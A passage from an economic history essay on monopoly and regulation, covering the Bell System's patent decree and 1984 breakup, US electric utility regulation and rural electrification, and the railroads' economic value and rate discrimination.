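Most of the increase came from small newcomers, meaning firms and individuals that had begun patenting within the previous ten years and held few patents. Their citations to Bell rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to trade licences for access to other companies' patents, which was little use to inventors with no patents to trade.

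The effect was modest in absolute terms. The 7,820 patents together received about 940 extra citations over six years, while Bell itself was filing about 540 patents a year. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but they call this an upper limit because it assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

They also make a larger but less convincing claim, that patenting rose by about 25 per cent in narrow fields where Bell had to license a patent, relative to similar fields where it did not. The Bell fields started with about 9.7 patents a year on average and the other fields with about 2.2. Patents then rose by about 31 per cent in the Bell fields and 24 per cent in the others. Most of the 25 per cent comes from comparing the number of patents added in each group, which favours the Bell fields because they started with more. The growth rates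 differ by only about 7 percentage points.

The 17 per cent figure has held up better. In a later version of the study, published under the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again find a lasting increase, and only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's summary of that version, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), dates the increase from 1956 and values it at no more than $5.8 billion. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) repeated the comparison without the transistor patents, and their estimates also work out at about 17 per cent.

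Bell itself built on its old patents a little less than before, but the increase elsewhere was larger. Its research spending kept pace with its revenue, though it moved more of its work into telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. Bell's case doesn't show that companies will keep inventing if they expect to lose their patents. Bell gave up only patents it already had, could still charge for new ones, and recovered its research costs from telephone customers. An ordinary company in a risky business would probably have reacted more strongly.

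### Why the telephone industry gained nothing

The government had brought the case to open the telephone equipment market to competition, but Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in invention in that field. They sorted the patents that cited Bell by how likely each was to be useful in making telephone equipment. Nearly all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to telephone equipment, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

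Outside telecommunications, Bell owned patents but sold no products. A small firm could use a Bell patent in a measuring instrument and sell the instrument to anyone, but a firm that used one to build a better telephone had almost no buyers, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. A witness told Congress that the right to make a product was "rather a useless thing" without a market for it. Stanley Barnes, one of the officials who handled the case, had predicted in 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates would be "only good window dressing".

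Bell's own telecommunications patenting showed no sign of slowing after 1956, so a lack of things left to invent in telephones is unlikely to be the main reason. Access to a monopolist's technology seems to help outsiders only if they can also reach customers. Customers had no general right to attach other companies' telephones until the Carterfone ruling of 1968, by which time all the free patents from before the lawsuit had expired.

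### Licensing the transistor

Bell had begun sharing the transistor, its most valuable invention, before the decree required it to. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then took a licence, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell set the royalty at 5 per cent of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and cut it to 2 per cent in 1953. It waived royalties on hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell, who had worked on such devices.

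Jack Kilby was one of those who came to learn from Bell. He later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. The founders of Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed the transistor to make radios. By 1957 they were selling a pocket model, which eventually sold more than 1.5 million units.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect with the same kind of matched comparison, using 72 transistor patents. Citations from other companies rose by about 135 per cent relative to the comparison group. Citations rose by the largest percentage among companies that had attended Bell's courses, but about two-thirds of the extra citations came from companies that had not. Many of them could have learned from the course notes, which Bell published and engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Here too, the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications.

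Citations did not rise further in 1956, when the royalties fell to zero. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than price. But the royalties were already low. A 2 per cent royalty on a $5 transistor was 10 cents, so the result doesn't show that inventors would have ignored a royalty of 30 per cent.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it is hard to find a fair comparison for an invention as important as the transistor. Watzinger and colleagues, who used a wider set of patents, put the increase at 52 per cent. To avoid relying on matched patents, Nagler and colleagues also compared citations to the same transistor patents from different groups. Citations from outside telecommunications rose sharply, but citations from within the industry, from Bell itself and from companies that already shared its patents changed much less. Nagler and colleagues could not tell whether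 licensing created new inventions or brought forward ones that somebody would have made later.

Bell's managers had reason to be generous because they were facing the government's lawsuit and did not want to draw attention to their power by charging high prices. Some engineers had another reason. Jack Morton, who led the work on manufacturing transistors, thought Bell would learn from the improvements other companies made. Both motives probably mattered, but Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. If he was right, the threat of a breakup helped spread the transistor beyond Bell, whose customers had paid for its invention.

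### The 1984 breakup

In 1974 the government sued again, with much the same complaint. It accused Bell of refusing to connect competing long-distance companies and other firms' equipment to its local networks, and of steering its equipment purchases to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. The Department of Defense again asked for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, said he would litigate it "to the eyeballs". He thought regulating a company's local prices gave it a reason to monopolise related markets where it could earn more.

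AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. The local operating companies became seven independent regional firms, which had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The agreement also freed AT&T from the 1956 ban on entering other businesses. AT&T wanted to sell computers, so this may be one reason it accepted.

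The 1956 decree had let Bell keep the operating companies that bought Western Electric's equipment, and the breakup made them independent. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimated how the breakup affected invention. They compared 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had gained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with other groups in the same branches of technology. Patenting by American inventors followed similar trends in both until 1982. From then until 1990, it was 19 per cent higher in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 extra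 patents a year. A model based on proportional growth gives similar results, so this estimate doesn't have the same problem as the 25 per cent figure for the 1956 decree.

Companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the whole increase. In 1956 most of the gain had come from newcomers, but this time 63 per cent of it came from firms that already held patents, usually in closely related technology. These firms apparently had the skills to compete with Bell and had been waiting for a chance to sell. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The number of technical subfields with at least one new patent rose by 7 per cent relative to the comparison groups.

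To measure the breakup's effect on Bell's own patenting, Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how much Bell would have patented had it stayed whole. They used a combination of patent counts from IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's count closely until 1981. AT&T and the other successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24 per cent. However, IBM made up nearly half the combination, and the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that led IBM to patent more, the estimate overstates Bell's drop.

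Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that the successors' output of top inventions rose by 37 per cent, or about 16 patents a year. They define top inventions as patents among the most-cited tenth in their field and year. The estimate depends on another mixture of companies, in which General Motors and DuPont have the largest shares, so it is safer to conclude that top inventions did not decline than that they increased.

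Watzinger and Schnitzer attribute the gain partly to Arrow's replacement effect, since Bell had little reason to invent things that would compete with its own services. In ProMarket, they add that AT&T took seven decades to offer a telephone in any colour but black. They think a breakup could help today if a company controls something its competitors need, as Bell controlled the local lines, and if those competitors are ready to enter the market.

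### How much can patents show?

Patents are a poor measure of invention. Companies patent trivial improvements and keep some important ones secret, and their patenting habits can change. Congress created a new federal appeals court for patents in 1982, which made patents more attractive just as AT&T agreed to be broken up. More competition may also have given telephone companies more reason to patent inventions they would have made anyway.

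The comparison between fields accounts for the new court reasonably well, because the court served inventors in both groups. To check whether companies were doing more research, Watzinger and Schnitzer looked at 78 companies outside the Bell System. In telecommunications, research spending rose from about 4 per cent of sales to about 6 per cent in 1983, and it grew faster than in similar industries. This is good evidence that the extra patents came from more research.

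Before the 1956 decree, a small firm that used a Bell idea without a licence had good reason not to cite it, but afterwards it could do so safely. Some of the 17 per cent rise in citations may therefore come from inventors acknowledging ideas they were already using. The check on General Electric and the other exempt companies can't rule this out, because those companies already had permission to use Bell's patents.

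The digital revolution is a bigger problem for the study of the 1984 breakup. Telephone networks were switching to digital equipment and optical fibre in the 1980s, and inventors might have rushed into the field even if Bell had stayed whole. When Watzinger and Schnitzer leave out patents on software and data transmission, the increase falls only from 19 to 16 per cent, so computing doesn't explain most of it. But they can't leave out digital switching or optical fibre without leaving out much of telecommunications. Foreign inventors also took out more American patents in these fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that the newly opened American market attracted them, but a worldwide boom in telecommunications would have had the same effect.

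They also studied the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil and found that oil-related patenting rose by about 15 per cent relative to similar technologies. The digital revolution can't explain that increase, though rapidly growing car sales might. Neither breakup is conclusive alone, but it would be a coincidence if an unrelated boom had produced the whole increase both times.

The loss of basic research is the hardest objection to answer. Information theory was mathematics, which nobody could patent, so patent counts would not show whether the breakup prevented another discovery of that kind. Watzinger and Schnitzer point to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. They also quote *Fortune*, which reported in 1989 that AT&T's research budget had grown from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988,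 and that basic research still received about a tenth of the laboratory's budget.

This shows that the laboratory did not collapse, but the list of prizes has no comparison group, and some of the prizewinning work was done before the breakup. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui, who shared the 1998 physics prize, published their discovery in 1982, while AT&T still owned the local telephone companies. Researchers who joined in the 1970s, when the laboratory was secure, could also have kept doing excellent work for years after its funding became less certain. In 1996, AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs as part of a new equipment company, Lucent, which had to compete for its customers. If basic research suffered mainly after that, a study that ends in 1990 would miss it.

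## Electricity: regulated monopolies and the homes they left out

After about 1920, Bell had hardly any American rivals to compare it with. Electric companies were monopolies too, but each only in its own territory, and states began regulating them at different times, so economists can compare prices and investment under different rules. The farms the companies did not serve provide another test, because the federal government began lending money to connect them in 1935.

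### Wires and power stations

A company that delivers electricity has to run wires past every building it might serve, and the wires cost nearly the same whether half the buildings buy or all of them do. Two companies serving the same street would each have to pay for a set of wires. A company also can't dig up its wires and use them elsewhere, so local distribution meets both of Joskow's conditions for regulation. The economist Richard Geddes points out that electric companies have dealt closely with local governments from the start because their wires need public streets.

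The case for monopoly in generating electricity is weaker. Early power stations produced direct current, which lost so much voltage with distance that each station could serve only a few blocks. Alternating current later let one large station serve many towns. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) uses census figures from 1917 to show that a station had to produce at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach the lowest cost, enough for about 710,000 average customers. Most towns had far fewer. But as people used more electricity, a region could use many such stations, while a street still needed only one set of wires.

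### Samuel Insull's bargain

Samuel Insull, Thomas Edison's former secretary, moved to Chicago in 1892 to run a small electric company. Within ten years he had a virtual monopoly on the city's central power supply. The Encyclopedia of Chicago attributes this to low rates and clever marketing. In 1902 he took a risk on the first modern turbine generator, which was much larger and more efficient than the steam engines it replaced.

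Insull also tried to keep his power stations busy. Homes used most of their electricity in the evening and factories used most of theirs during the day, so one station could serve both. Suppose each kilowatt of capacity costs $30 a year. That expense adds 3 cents to each kilowatt-hour if customers use the capacity for 1,000 hours a year, but only 1 cent if they use it for 3,000. A low rate that attracted a factory or a streetcar line could therefore reduce costs for everyone.

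In an 1898 speech, excerpted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*, Insull told other electric companies that competition frightened investors and made capital expensive. He proposed that each company should have a territory to itself, and that public bodies should set its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit". He argued that a safer monopoly would pay less interest and could therefore charge less. State regulation was also his way of avoiding a takeover by the city and its corrupt politicians, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank.

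Massachusetts had set up a state commission in 1887, and 28 more states did so between 1905 and 1915. Illinois created its commission in 1913, with Insull's support. The industry grew quickly in these years:

| | Start of the century | 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Residential price per kilowatt-hour | Just under 17 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Homes with electricity | 8% (1907) | 67% |
| Heat from fuel needed per kilowatt-hour | 92,500 British thermal units (1902) | 20,700 |

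Consumer prices in general rose over the same period, so the real price of electricity fell by more than the table shows. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors also benefited factories by letting them produce more with the same labour and equipment.

Edison's first station in New York charged about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1882. Prices fell by roughly 2 per cent a year from then until 1900, while companies still competed for city centres, and by more than 3 per cent a year from 1900 to 1932. Telephone prices, by contrast, fell fastest under competition. But turbines also came into use in the later period, and the fuel needed for each unit of electricity fell by more than three-quarters. Competing companies would have had turbines too, although small companies might not have had enough customers to use them well.

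### A mistake in a famous study

For decades economists assumed that state commissions kept electricity prices down. George Stigler and Claire Friedland first tested this in 1962, in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* They compared states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no commission, and allowed for differences in income, urban population, fuel prices and water power. Prices in the regulated states appeared to be less than 5 per cent lower, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The result made many economists doubt that regulation had much effect.

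Friedland later found that the calculation was wrong. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that regulated states were marked with a 10 instead of a 1, and that common logarithms were used instead of natural ones. Suppose regulation cuts prices by a quarter, to 0.75 of their former level. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is about −0.29, but the common logarithm is only −0.125. Marking regulated states with a 10 then divides the estimate by ten, to −0.0125, which looks like a fall of about 1 per cent. With both mistakes corrected, Stigler and Friedland's data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half.

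The correction doesn't prove that the commissions worked. The result is still statistically weak, and cities in the states without commissions controlled electric companies through franchise contracts, so the comparison is between state and city control.

In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), Gregg Jarrell found that states with competitive power markets were the first to set up commissions, and that prices and profits rose afterwards. Lyon and Wilson describe his result as prices falling more slowly than in other states, which makes more sense for a period when electricity was getting cheaper nearly everywhere. They also note that the states that regulated first already had lower rates. If so, the low prices in regulated states in Stigler and Friedland's data may predate the commissions.

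### Capture or protection?

Jarrell concluded that the companies had captured their regulators, meaning that the commissions served the industry instead of its customers. A company could gain more from a commission that kept out competitors than from the freedom to set its own prices. *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995) also found that regulators responded more to the companies' concerns and tended to use their powers when prices and profits were falling.

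*Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities* (Neufeld, 2008) gives a kinder explanation. Suppose a power station costs 10 a year in interest and wear, and 5 a year in fuel and wages. Nobody will build it unless they expect to earn at least 15 a year. Once it is built, though, the owner will keep running it for anything above 5, so city officials can take up to 10 a year through low rates or bribes. Some cities did threaten to license a competitor unless the company paid. On this view, companies wanted state commissions to protect them from city politicians, and customers could gain too, because investors would be more willing to fund new stations. Neufeld found that states with more generating capacity per person, and so more for officials to take, adopted regulation earlier.

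But protecting investors doesn't obviously require a monopoly. In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Giberson asks why a state couldn't have protected several competing companies from their cities, and what stopped the state from exploiting the companies itself. The benefit to investors also seems to have been modest. Neufeld and William Hausman (2002) studied utility bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation reduced borrowing costs only slightly. Insull was right that regulation would reduce them, but he probably exaggerated by how much.

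Either explanation could account for higher prices, so Lyon and Wilson tried to separate the two by looking at investment. If state commissions protected investors, companies should have built more generating capacity. If companies had captured the commissions, they should have raised prices, sold less electricity and needed less capacity. Lyon and Wilson tracked each state's capacity at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937, allowing for population, manufacturing and how much capacity the state already had.

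They found less investment under state regulation. Without state regulation, private capacity more than doubled every five years on average. In one of their main estimates, regulation cut that growth rate by almost half. They calculate that under city control, the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more capacity in 1937. The figure is 195 per cent for fast-growing California and 2 per cent for New Hampshire.

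This is evidence for capture, but the size of the effect is doubtful. An estimate that doesn't allow for fixed differences between states shows almost no effect, and by the 1920s few states without commissions were left for comparison. Hausman and Neufeld also found higher output in regulated states, while Lyon and Wilson found that output grew more slowly. Commissions probably did less for customers than Insull promised, but the evidence doesn't show that customers would have paid less without them.

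### Why a limit on profit can raise costs

Insull's formula of cost plus a reasonable profit also gave companies a reason to spend too much on equipment. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this problem in 1962. Electric utilities, like Bell, could usually recover their running costs and earn a set percentage on the capital they had invested. If K is the capital, s the return that regulators allow and r the return that investors require, the most the company can earn above the cost of its capital is

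(s − r) × K

If s is higher than r, the company can raise this limit by using more capital, even where fuel or labour would do the job more cheaply. Suppose investors require 6 per cent, regulators allow 8 per cent, and a utility can choose between two ways of producing the same electricity:

| | Cheaper method | Method with more capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 150 |
| Fuel and labour per year | 10 | 8 |
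| Full yearly cost, with capital at 6% | 16 | 17 |
| What customers pay, with capital at 8% | 18 | 20 |
| Profit above the cost of capital | 2 | 3 |

The second method wastes 1 a year, but the company earns 1 more and customers pay 2 more. The Averch–Johnson effect disappears if regulators allow a return of exactly 6 per cent, but regulators rarely know what return investors require, and if they set it too low the company will stop building. Regulators can also refuse to count wasteful spending when they set prices. Because they review prices only occasionally, a company that cuts its costs can keep the savings until the next review.

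A rule favouring capital could be consistent with the low investment that Lyon and Wilson found. In theory, a utility will use too much capital for the amount of electricity it sells. But if a captured commission allows a higher return, the company can raise its price and sell less, so it may need less capital in total.

American utilities ordered 131 nuclear reactors between 1971 and 1974, and cancelled 63 between 1975 and 1980 after demand slowed and costs rose. The Averch–Johnson effect may have encouraged the orders, but demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, and a company that expected this to continue would have ordered a lot of capacity anyway. In the 1980s, regulators punished waste by refusing to let some utilities charge customers for all their nuclear spending, but this also led other nuclear owners in the same states to cut their investment, according to research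 that Lyon and Wilson cite.

### The farms without power

By 1932 more than 80 per cent of urban homes had electricity, but few farms did. The Rural Electrification Administration's official history, *Rural Lines—USA*, puts the share of farms with power from a central station at 10.9 per cent in 1935. Engineers had known how to send power 100 miles since 1915, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station, so distance alone doesn't explain the gap. Companies usually asked farmers to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for the line, and then charged them more for electricity than people in town paid.

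President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 and put Morris Cooke, an electrical engineer, in charge. Cooke had already published a study concluding that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed. He expected private utilities to borrow the REA's money and build the lines. But a committee of utilities told him that rural electrification was "a social rather than an economic problem". The committee said that very few farms that needed electricity for major work still lacked it, and that the obstacle for the others was the cost of wiring and appliances. Many in the industry also thought farmers were too poor to pay for electricity. Cooke called this nonsense in his first radio message as head of the REA, pointing out that in the Mississippi Valley seven farms had a car, and four had a telephone, for every one with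 electricity.

The committee offered to use all the money the REA had available, but Cooke declined because farmers' cooperatives and public bodies had sound projects waiting. A few individual companies applied, but he thought their rates were far too high. Many others never applied because they expected to lose money at the rates the REA required. Customer-owned cooperatives received about 90 per cent of the loans.

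The companies were probably right that most rural lines would lose money at the costs they were used to. Figures in *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) allow a rough check. A typical REA loan of $230,000, repaid over 25 years at about 3 per cent interest, paid for 250 miles of line to 800 customers. The repayments come to $1.36 a month per customer. At the older cost of $2,000 a mile and the 6 per cent interest that private lenders usually charged, each customer would have had to pay about $4 a month before buying any electricity.

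But REA engineers cut the cost of building lines to $850 a mile by doubling the distance between poles, leaving out bulky hardware and having crews work as if on an assembly line. Even at 6 per cent interest, the typical project would then have cost each customer about $1.85 a month. Cheaper construction therefore mattered much more than the subsidised loans. The companies had been in business for half a century and could have made the same changes, but they had little reason to try because they had no competitor in the countryside.

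By 1940 REA loans had connected more than 956,000 farms, which more than doubled the number with electricity in five years. Kitchens and Fishback studied the effects in 1,377 mostly rural counties by comparing each county's changes between about 1930 and 1940 with the amount it had borrowed per farm. They adjusted for the county's earlier conditions, other New Deal funding, and distance from existing power stations and lines, since the REA preferred places that were cheap to connect.

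In a county with the average loan, the value of output per farm fell by 5 per cent over the decade because of the Depression, but without the loan it would have fallen by about 10 per cent. The loans also raised the value of farmland and account for about 13 per cent of the fall in infant mortality in the counties that received them. They had only small effects on shops and factories.

Farmers who organised a cooperative may have been more enterprising than others, which would make the loans look more effective than they were. Kitchens and Fishback therefore tested whether counties that later borrowed more had already been improving faster in the 1920s, and found no sign that they had. The test can't rule out differences that appeared only in the 1930s, but it makes the result more believable.

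The low interest rate was worth about 19 per cent of a typical loan, compared with borrowing at 5 per cent. Cooperatives also paid no income tax. But nearly all of them repaid what they owed. By the end of 1942, borrowers had repaid 37 per cent of the loans in full and were ahead of schedule on another 53 per cent. The lines were therefore a sound investment with cheap public credit, though a private company paying 6 per cent interest and taxes might not have made money on them.

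By 1920, after Bell's rivals had spent a quarter of a century signing up rural customers, the telephone had reached 39 per cent of farms. Comparing the spread of electricity with that of the telephone is unfair to the electric companies, because a power line costs more than a telephone line. Even so, the most profitable protected territories were in the cities, and regulators did not make the companies extend service much beyond them.

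### The collapse of the holding companies

State commissions could regulate a local utility, but they had little power over the company that owned it. By the late 1920s, sixteen holding companies, which existed to own shares in other companies, controlled more than 75 per cent of American electricity generation. Many owned utilities through several layers of companies, which let them control a great deal with very little money.

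Suppose a utility has $100 million of assets, half paid for with bonds and half with shares. A holding company can control it by buying half the shares for $25 million. If the holding company also raises half its money from bonds, somebody can control both companies by buying $6.25 million of the holding company's shares. Adding a second holding company, financed the same way, lowers the cost of control to about $1.6 million.

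The same structure multiplies losses, because each layer has to pay its bondholders before its shareholders. If the utility earns $6 million and all the bonds pay 5 per cent, shareholders in the top company earn 13 per cent. If the utility's earnings fall by a quarter, that return drops to 1 per cent, and a slightly larger fall leaves the top company unable to pay its debts.

Electricity generation fell by 14 per cent between 1929 and 1932, and Insull's main holding companies failed in 1932. Shareholders lost heavily, but the local utilities kept supplying power. Prosecutors charged Insull with fraud, but juries acquitted him. In *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958), the historian Forrest McDonald thinks the public made him a scapegoat, and finds it ironic that people demanding regulation turned on one of its main advocates.

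The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 put the holding companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, and led to the breakup of most of the sprawling groups. Congress also gave a federal commission authority over wholesale power sold across state lines. Effective regulation of the companies' ownership came almost thirty years after the first wave of state commissions, and only after a financial collapse.

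Congress repealed the holding company act in 2005. Electric utilities still spend heavily on politics. Van Orden reports in *Power Play* that they gave $115 million to state-level candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle. Researchers disagree about whether such donations influence regulators.

### Public grids and competing generators

Britain built its national grid through a public corporation instead. In the early 1920s it had many small power stations and no national network, and electricity cost more than in the United States. In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build the grid. The Board borrowed at fixed interest without a government guarantee and bought power from the most efficient stations first. Within about nine years Britain had caught up with the best American practice.

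This was a much better result than most state telephone monopolies had achieved. One likely reason is that the board had no older business to protect, while many telephone ministries also ran the telegraph. Public ownership did less well later. The government nationalised the rest of the industry in 1948. Over the following decades, running costs were high, and political pressure kept the industry buying from uncompetitive British suppliers. The government began selling the industry in 1990.

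American reformers in the 1990s tried to introduce competition without building a second set of wires. Federal rules required owners of transmission lines to carry other generators' power on equal terms, a form of common carriage, and some states made utilities sell their power stations. Independent producers' share of the country's electricity generation has risen from almost none in the early 1990s to almost 40 per cent now.

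Retail prices did not clearly fall as a result. In states where the new rules gave independent producers more of the market, customers paid about as much as they would have otherwise, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate saving. Supply became less reliable. Separating power stations from wires may have lost some of the efficiency of running them together. In a wholesale market, the most expensive station needed at any moment also sets the price for all the others, so savings at cheaper stations may go to their owners rather than to customers. England and Wales did better. Their power stations became more efficient, and customers gained more once competition strengthened in the late 1990s.

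## Railroads: large gains, local monopolies and costs borne by others

No company controlled American railroads the way Bell controlled the telephone. An electric company had a legal territory, but a railroad's power over its customers depended on where they lived. Several railroads competed for freight between Chicago and New York, as did boats on the Great Lakes and the Erie Canal. A farm town along one of those lines often had only one railroad and no canal. The economist Arthur Hadley noted that rates fell by about half between 1850 and 1880, although wages and many prices rose. American Heritage, which quotes him, adds that he was describing the competitive trunk routes, and that a railroad with a monopoly "charged what the traffic would bear".

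Until 1905 the Great Northern Railway had almost no competition in a strip of North Dakota and Minnesota nearly as large as Vermont and New Hampshire combined. When it refused to build one branch, local farmers and businesspeople built 23 miles of railroad themselves. Then a rival, the Soo Line, started a 300-mile line through the middle of this territory. The Great Northern rushed to build branches it had not thought worth building before, and the two companies founded 51 towns in one year (Syverson 2024, *Spatial Competition, Strategic Entry Responses, and the North Dakota Railroad War*).

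Bell's rivals had also brought telephones to neglected places, but a railroad costs far more to duplicate. Syverson estimates that the Soo's line would probably have lost a little money even if the Great Northern had done nothing. Railroads have since abandoned most of the branch lines in the area, and by 2020 the towns had less than 40 per cent of their 1910 population. But the towns grew until 1930, and the surrounding counties later lost people too. Farmers had a shorter trip to the railroad for decades, so it isn't clear that building the lines was a waste.

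### What were the railroads worth?

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by water and wagon. He called the answer the social saving. As Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, defines it,

social saving = (cost per unit without railroads − cost per unit with them) × amount shipped with them

Fogel estimated that shipping farm goods by rail saved about 2.7 per cent of national income. His upper limit for the saving from railroads as a whole was about 5 per cent, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Many historians had thought railroads indispensable to American growth, but that upper limit equals roughly one year of growth.

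The method can overstate the benefit, because people would have shipped less without railroads. Suppose a town ships 100 tons by rail at $5 a ton, and a canal would charge $8. The social saving is $300. But if the town would ship only 60 tons at $8, losing the railroad would cost it $240. It would pay $3 more on each of those 60 tons and lose an average of $1.50 in benefit on each of the 40 it no longer shipped.

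Other errors make the calculation understate the gains from railroads. Economic historians usually have records of prices and not of costs, so the calculation omits whatever a railroad kept as profit. Boats might also have charged more than their 1890 rates if there had been no trains. Schmitz, in *Competition at Work*, found that water carriers tended towards monopoly and that competition from railroads pushed their prices down.

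*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) uses the value of farmland instead. It works out the cheapest route between every pair of counties and gives each county a score for market access, which is higher if large markets are cheap to reach. A new line hundreds of miles away can raise a county's score, which helps separate the effect of railroads from their tendency to be built where farming was already growing. The paper estimates that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60 per cent. That is equivalent to losing about 3.2 per cent of national income a year, close to Fogel's figure. The main objection is that land values miss any gain that never reaches landowners, such as a factory's extra profit.

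In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) tried to measure those gains. Manufacturers in their data spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. This gap can arise when firms charge high prices or can't borrow enough to expand. If better transport leads a county's factories to use another $80 of inputs and sell another $100 of goods, the economy gains $20, even if no factory becomes more efficient. Fogel's method counts only the savings on transport, so it leaves out this $20.

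Their answer depends heavily on how many people would have lived in the United States without railroads. If the population had stayed the same, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower. This loss is in addition to Fogel's 2.7 per cent, making the total about three times his estimate. If people had stayed away or left until the remaining workers were as well off as they were with railroads, the population would have been 66 per cent smaller and the loss 26.7 per cent. If only immigrants and their American-born children had been absent, the loss would have been 14 per cent.

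Much of the 26.7 per cent loss comes from having fewer people in the country, and those people would have produced something elsewhere. The figure also depends on assuming that farms had gaps as large as those in factories. Without that assumption, the loss falls to 16.5 per cent. But in the version where the loss is only 5.5 per cent, workers' living standards still fall by about a third because they crowd into fewer places.

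| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly loss without railroads, 1890 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra cost of moving the same freight by water and wagon | 2.7% of national income for farm goods, at most about 5% overall | Ignores changes outside transport |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower farmland values | 3.2% of national income | Misses gains that don't reach landowners |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Lost output where firms use too few inputs | 5.5% with the same population, 26.7% with a much smaller one | Depends on how many people would have come |

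All of these estimates compare having railroads with having none, rather than monopoly with competition, so even the largest doesn't show whether monopoly helped.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg come closer to that question by estimating the effect of doubling all railroad rates. Productivity would have been 8.7 per cent lower, compared with 26.7 per cent lower without any railroads on the same assumption about population. Even very expensive railroads would therefore have been much better than none, which fits their estimate that the owners kept only about 7 per cent of the social return. But a loss of 8.7 per cent is bigger than Fogel's figure for everything the railroads contributed, so owners' prices can do great damage even when the technology is hugely beneficial.

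*Railroad Barons and American Economic Growth* (Pfander, 2024) directly compares monopoly with competition. It models a single profit-seeking carrier setting every freight rate in the country, and estimates how much more farms would have produced at competitive rates. In 1910, half of all counties would have gained 0.2 per cent or less, and a quarter would have gained more than about 1 per cent. A few would have more than doubled their output. The largest losses from monopoly were in small, remote counties, mostly on the frontier. Pfander had no records of actual rates or shipments between counties, so he simulated both. He treats the results as upper limits because many routes did have competition. The uneven pattern is more believable than the exact numbers, and it would explain how railroads could enrich the country while farmers on the plains hated them.

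### Paying more for the shorter trip

The Wabash railway once charged 25 cents per hundred pounds to send goods from Gilman, Illinois, to New York. On the same day it charged 15 cents from Peoria, 86 miles farther away, where shippers could also use other railroads or a river. Economists have a respectable defence of such pricing, though it looked like robbery to people in Gilman.

Suppose a railroad runs 500 miles from a river town to a port, passing a farm town 300 miles from the port. Each town ships 100,000 tons a year whatever the rate. Running the trains costs $4 a ton from the river town and $3 from the farm town, and the track costs $600,000 a year however much traffic it carries. Boats will carry goods from the river town for $6 a ton, so the railroad can't charge more than $6 there. At that rate, the river town pays $200,000 a year towards the track. To cover the other $400,000,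 the railroad has to charge the farm town $7 a ton.

| Policy | River town's rate | Farm town's rate | Railroad's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rate for the shorter trip | $6 | $7 | 0 |
| Same rate for both | $6 | $6 | −$100,000 |
| Railroad gives up the river traffic | $6, by boat | $9 | 0 |
| Railroad charges the farm town all it can | $6 | $12 | $500,000 |

A law against charging more for the shorter trip could therefore hurt the farm town. If the railroad charges both towns $6, it can't pay for its track. If it gives up the river traffic instead, the farm town has to pay for all the track and its rate rises to $9. The farm town is better off when the river town pays something, even if that is less than the farm town pays.

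The last row shows the limit of this defence. If farmers will pay up to $12 before they turn to wagons, an unregulated railroad will charge $12. The farm town pays more for the shorter trip whether the railroad is just covering its costs or making a large profit, so the pattern of rates can't show which is happening. Anderson and Wilson (2005), in *Spatial Modeling in Transportation II*, reach a similar result in a model where a railroad competes with trucks and barges. The railroad sets its price to beat theirs, or charges its monopoly price where that is lower.

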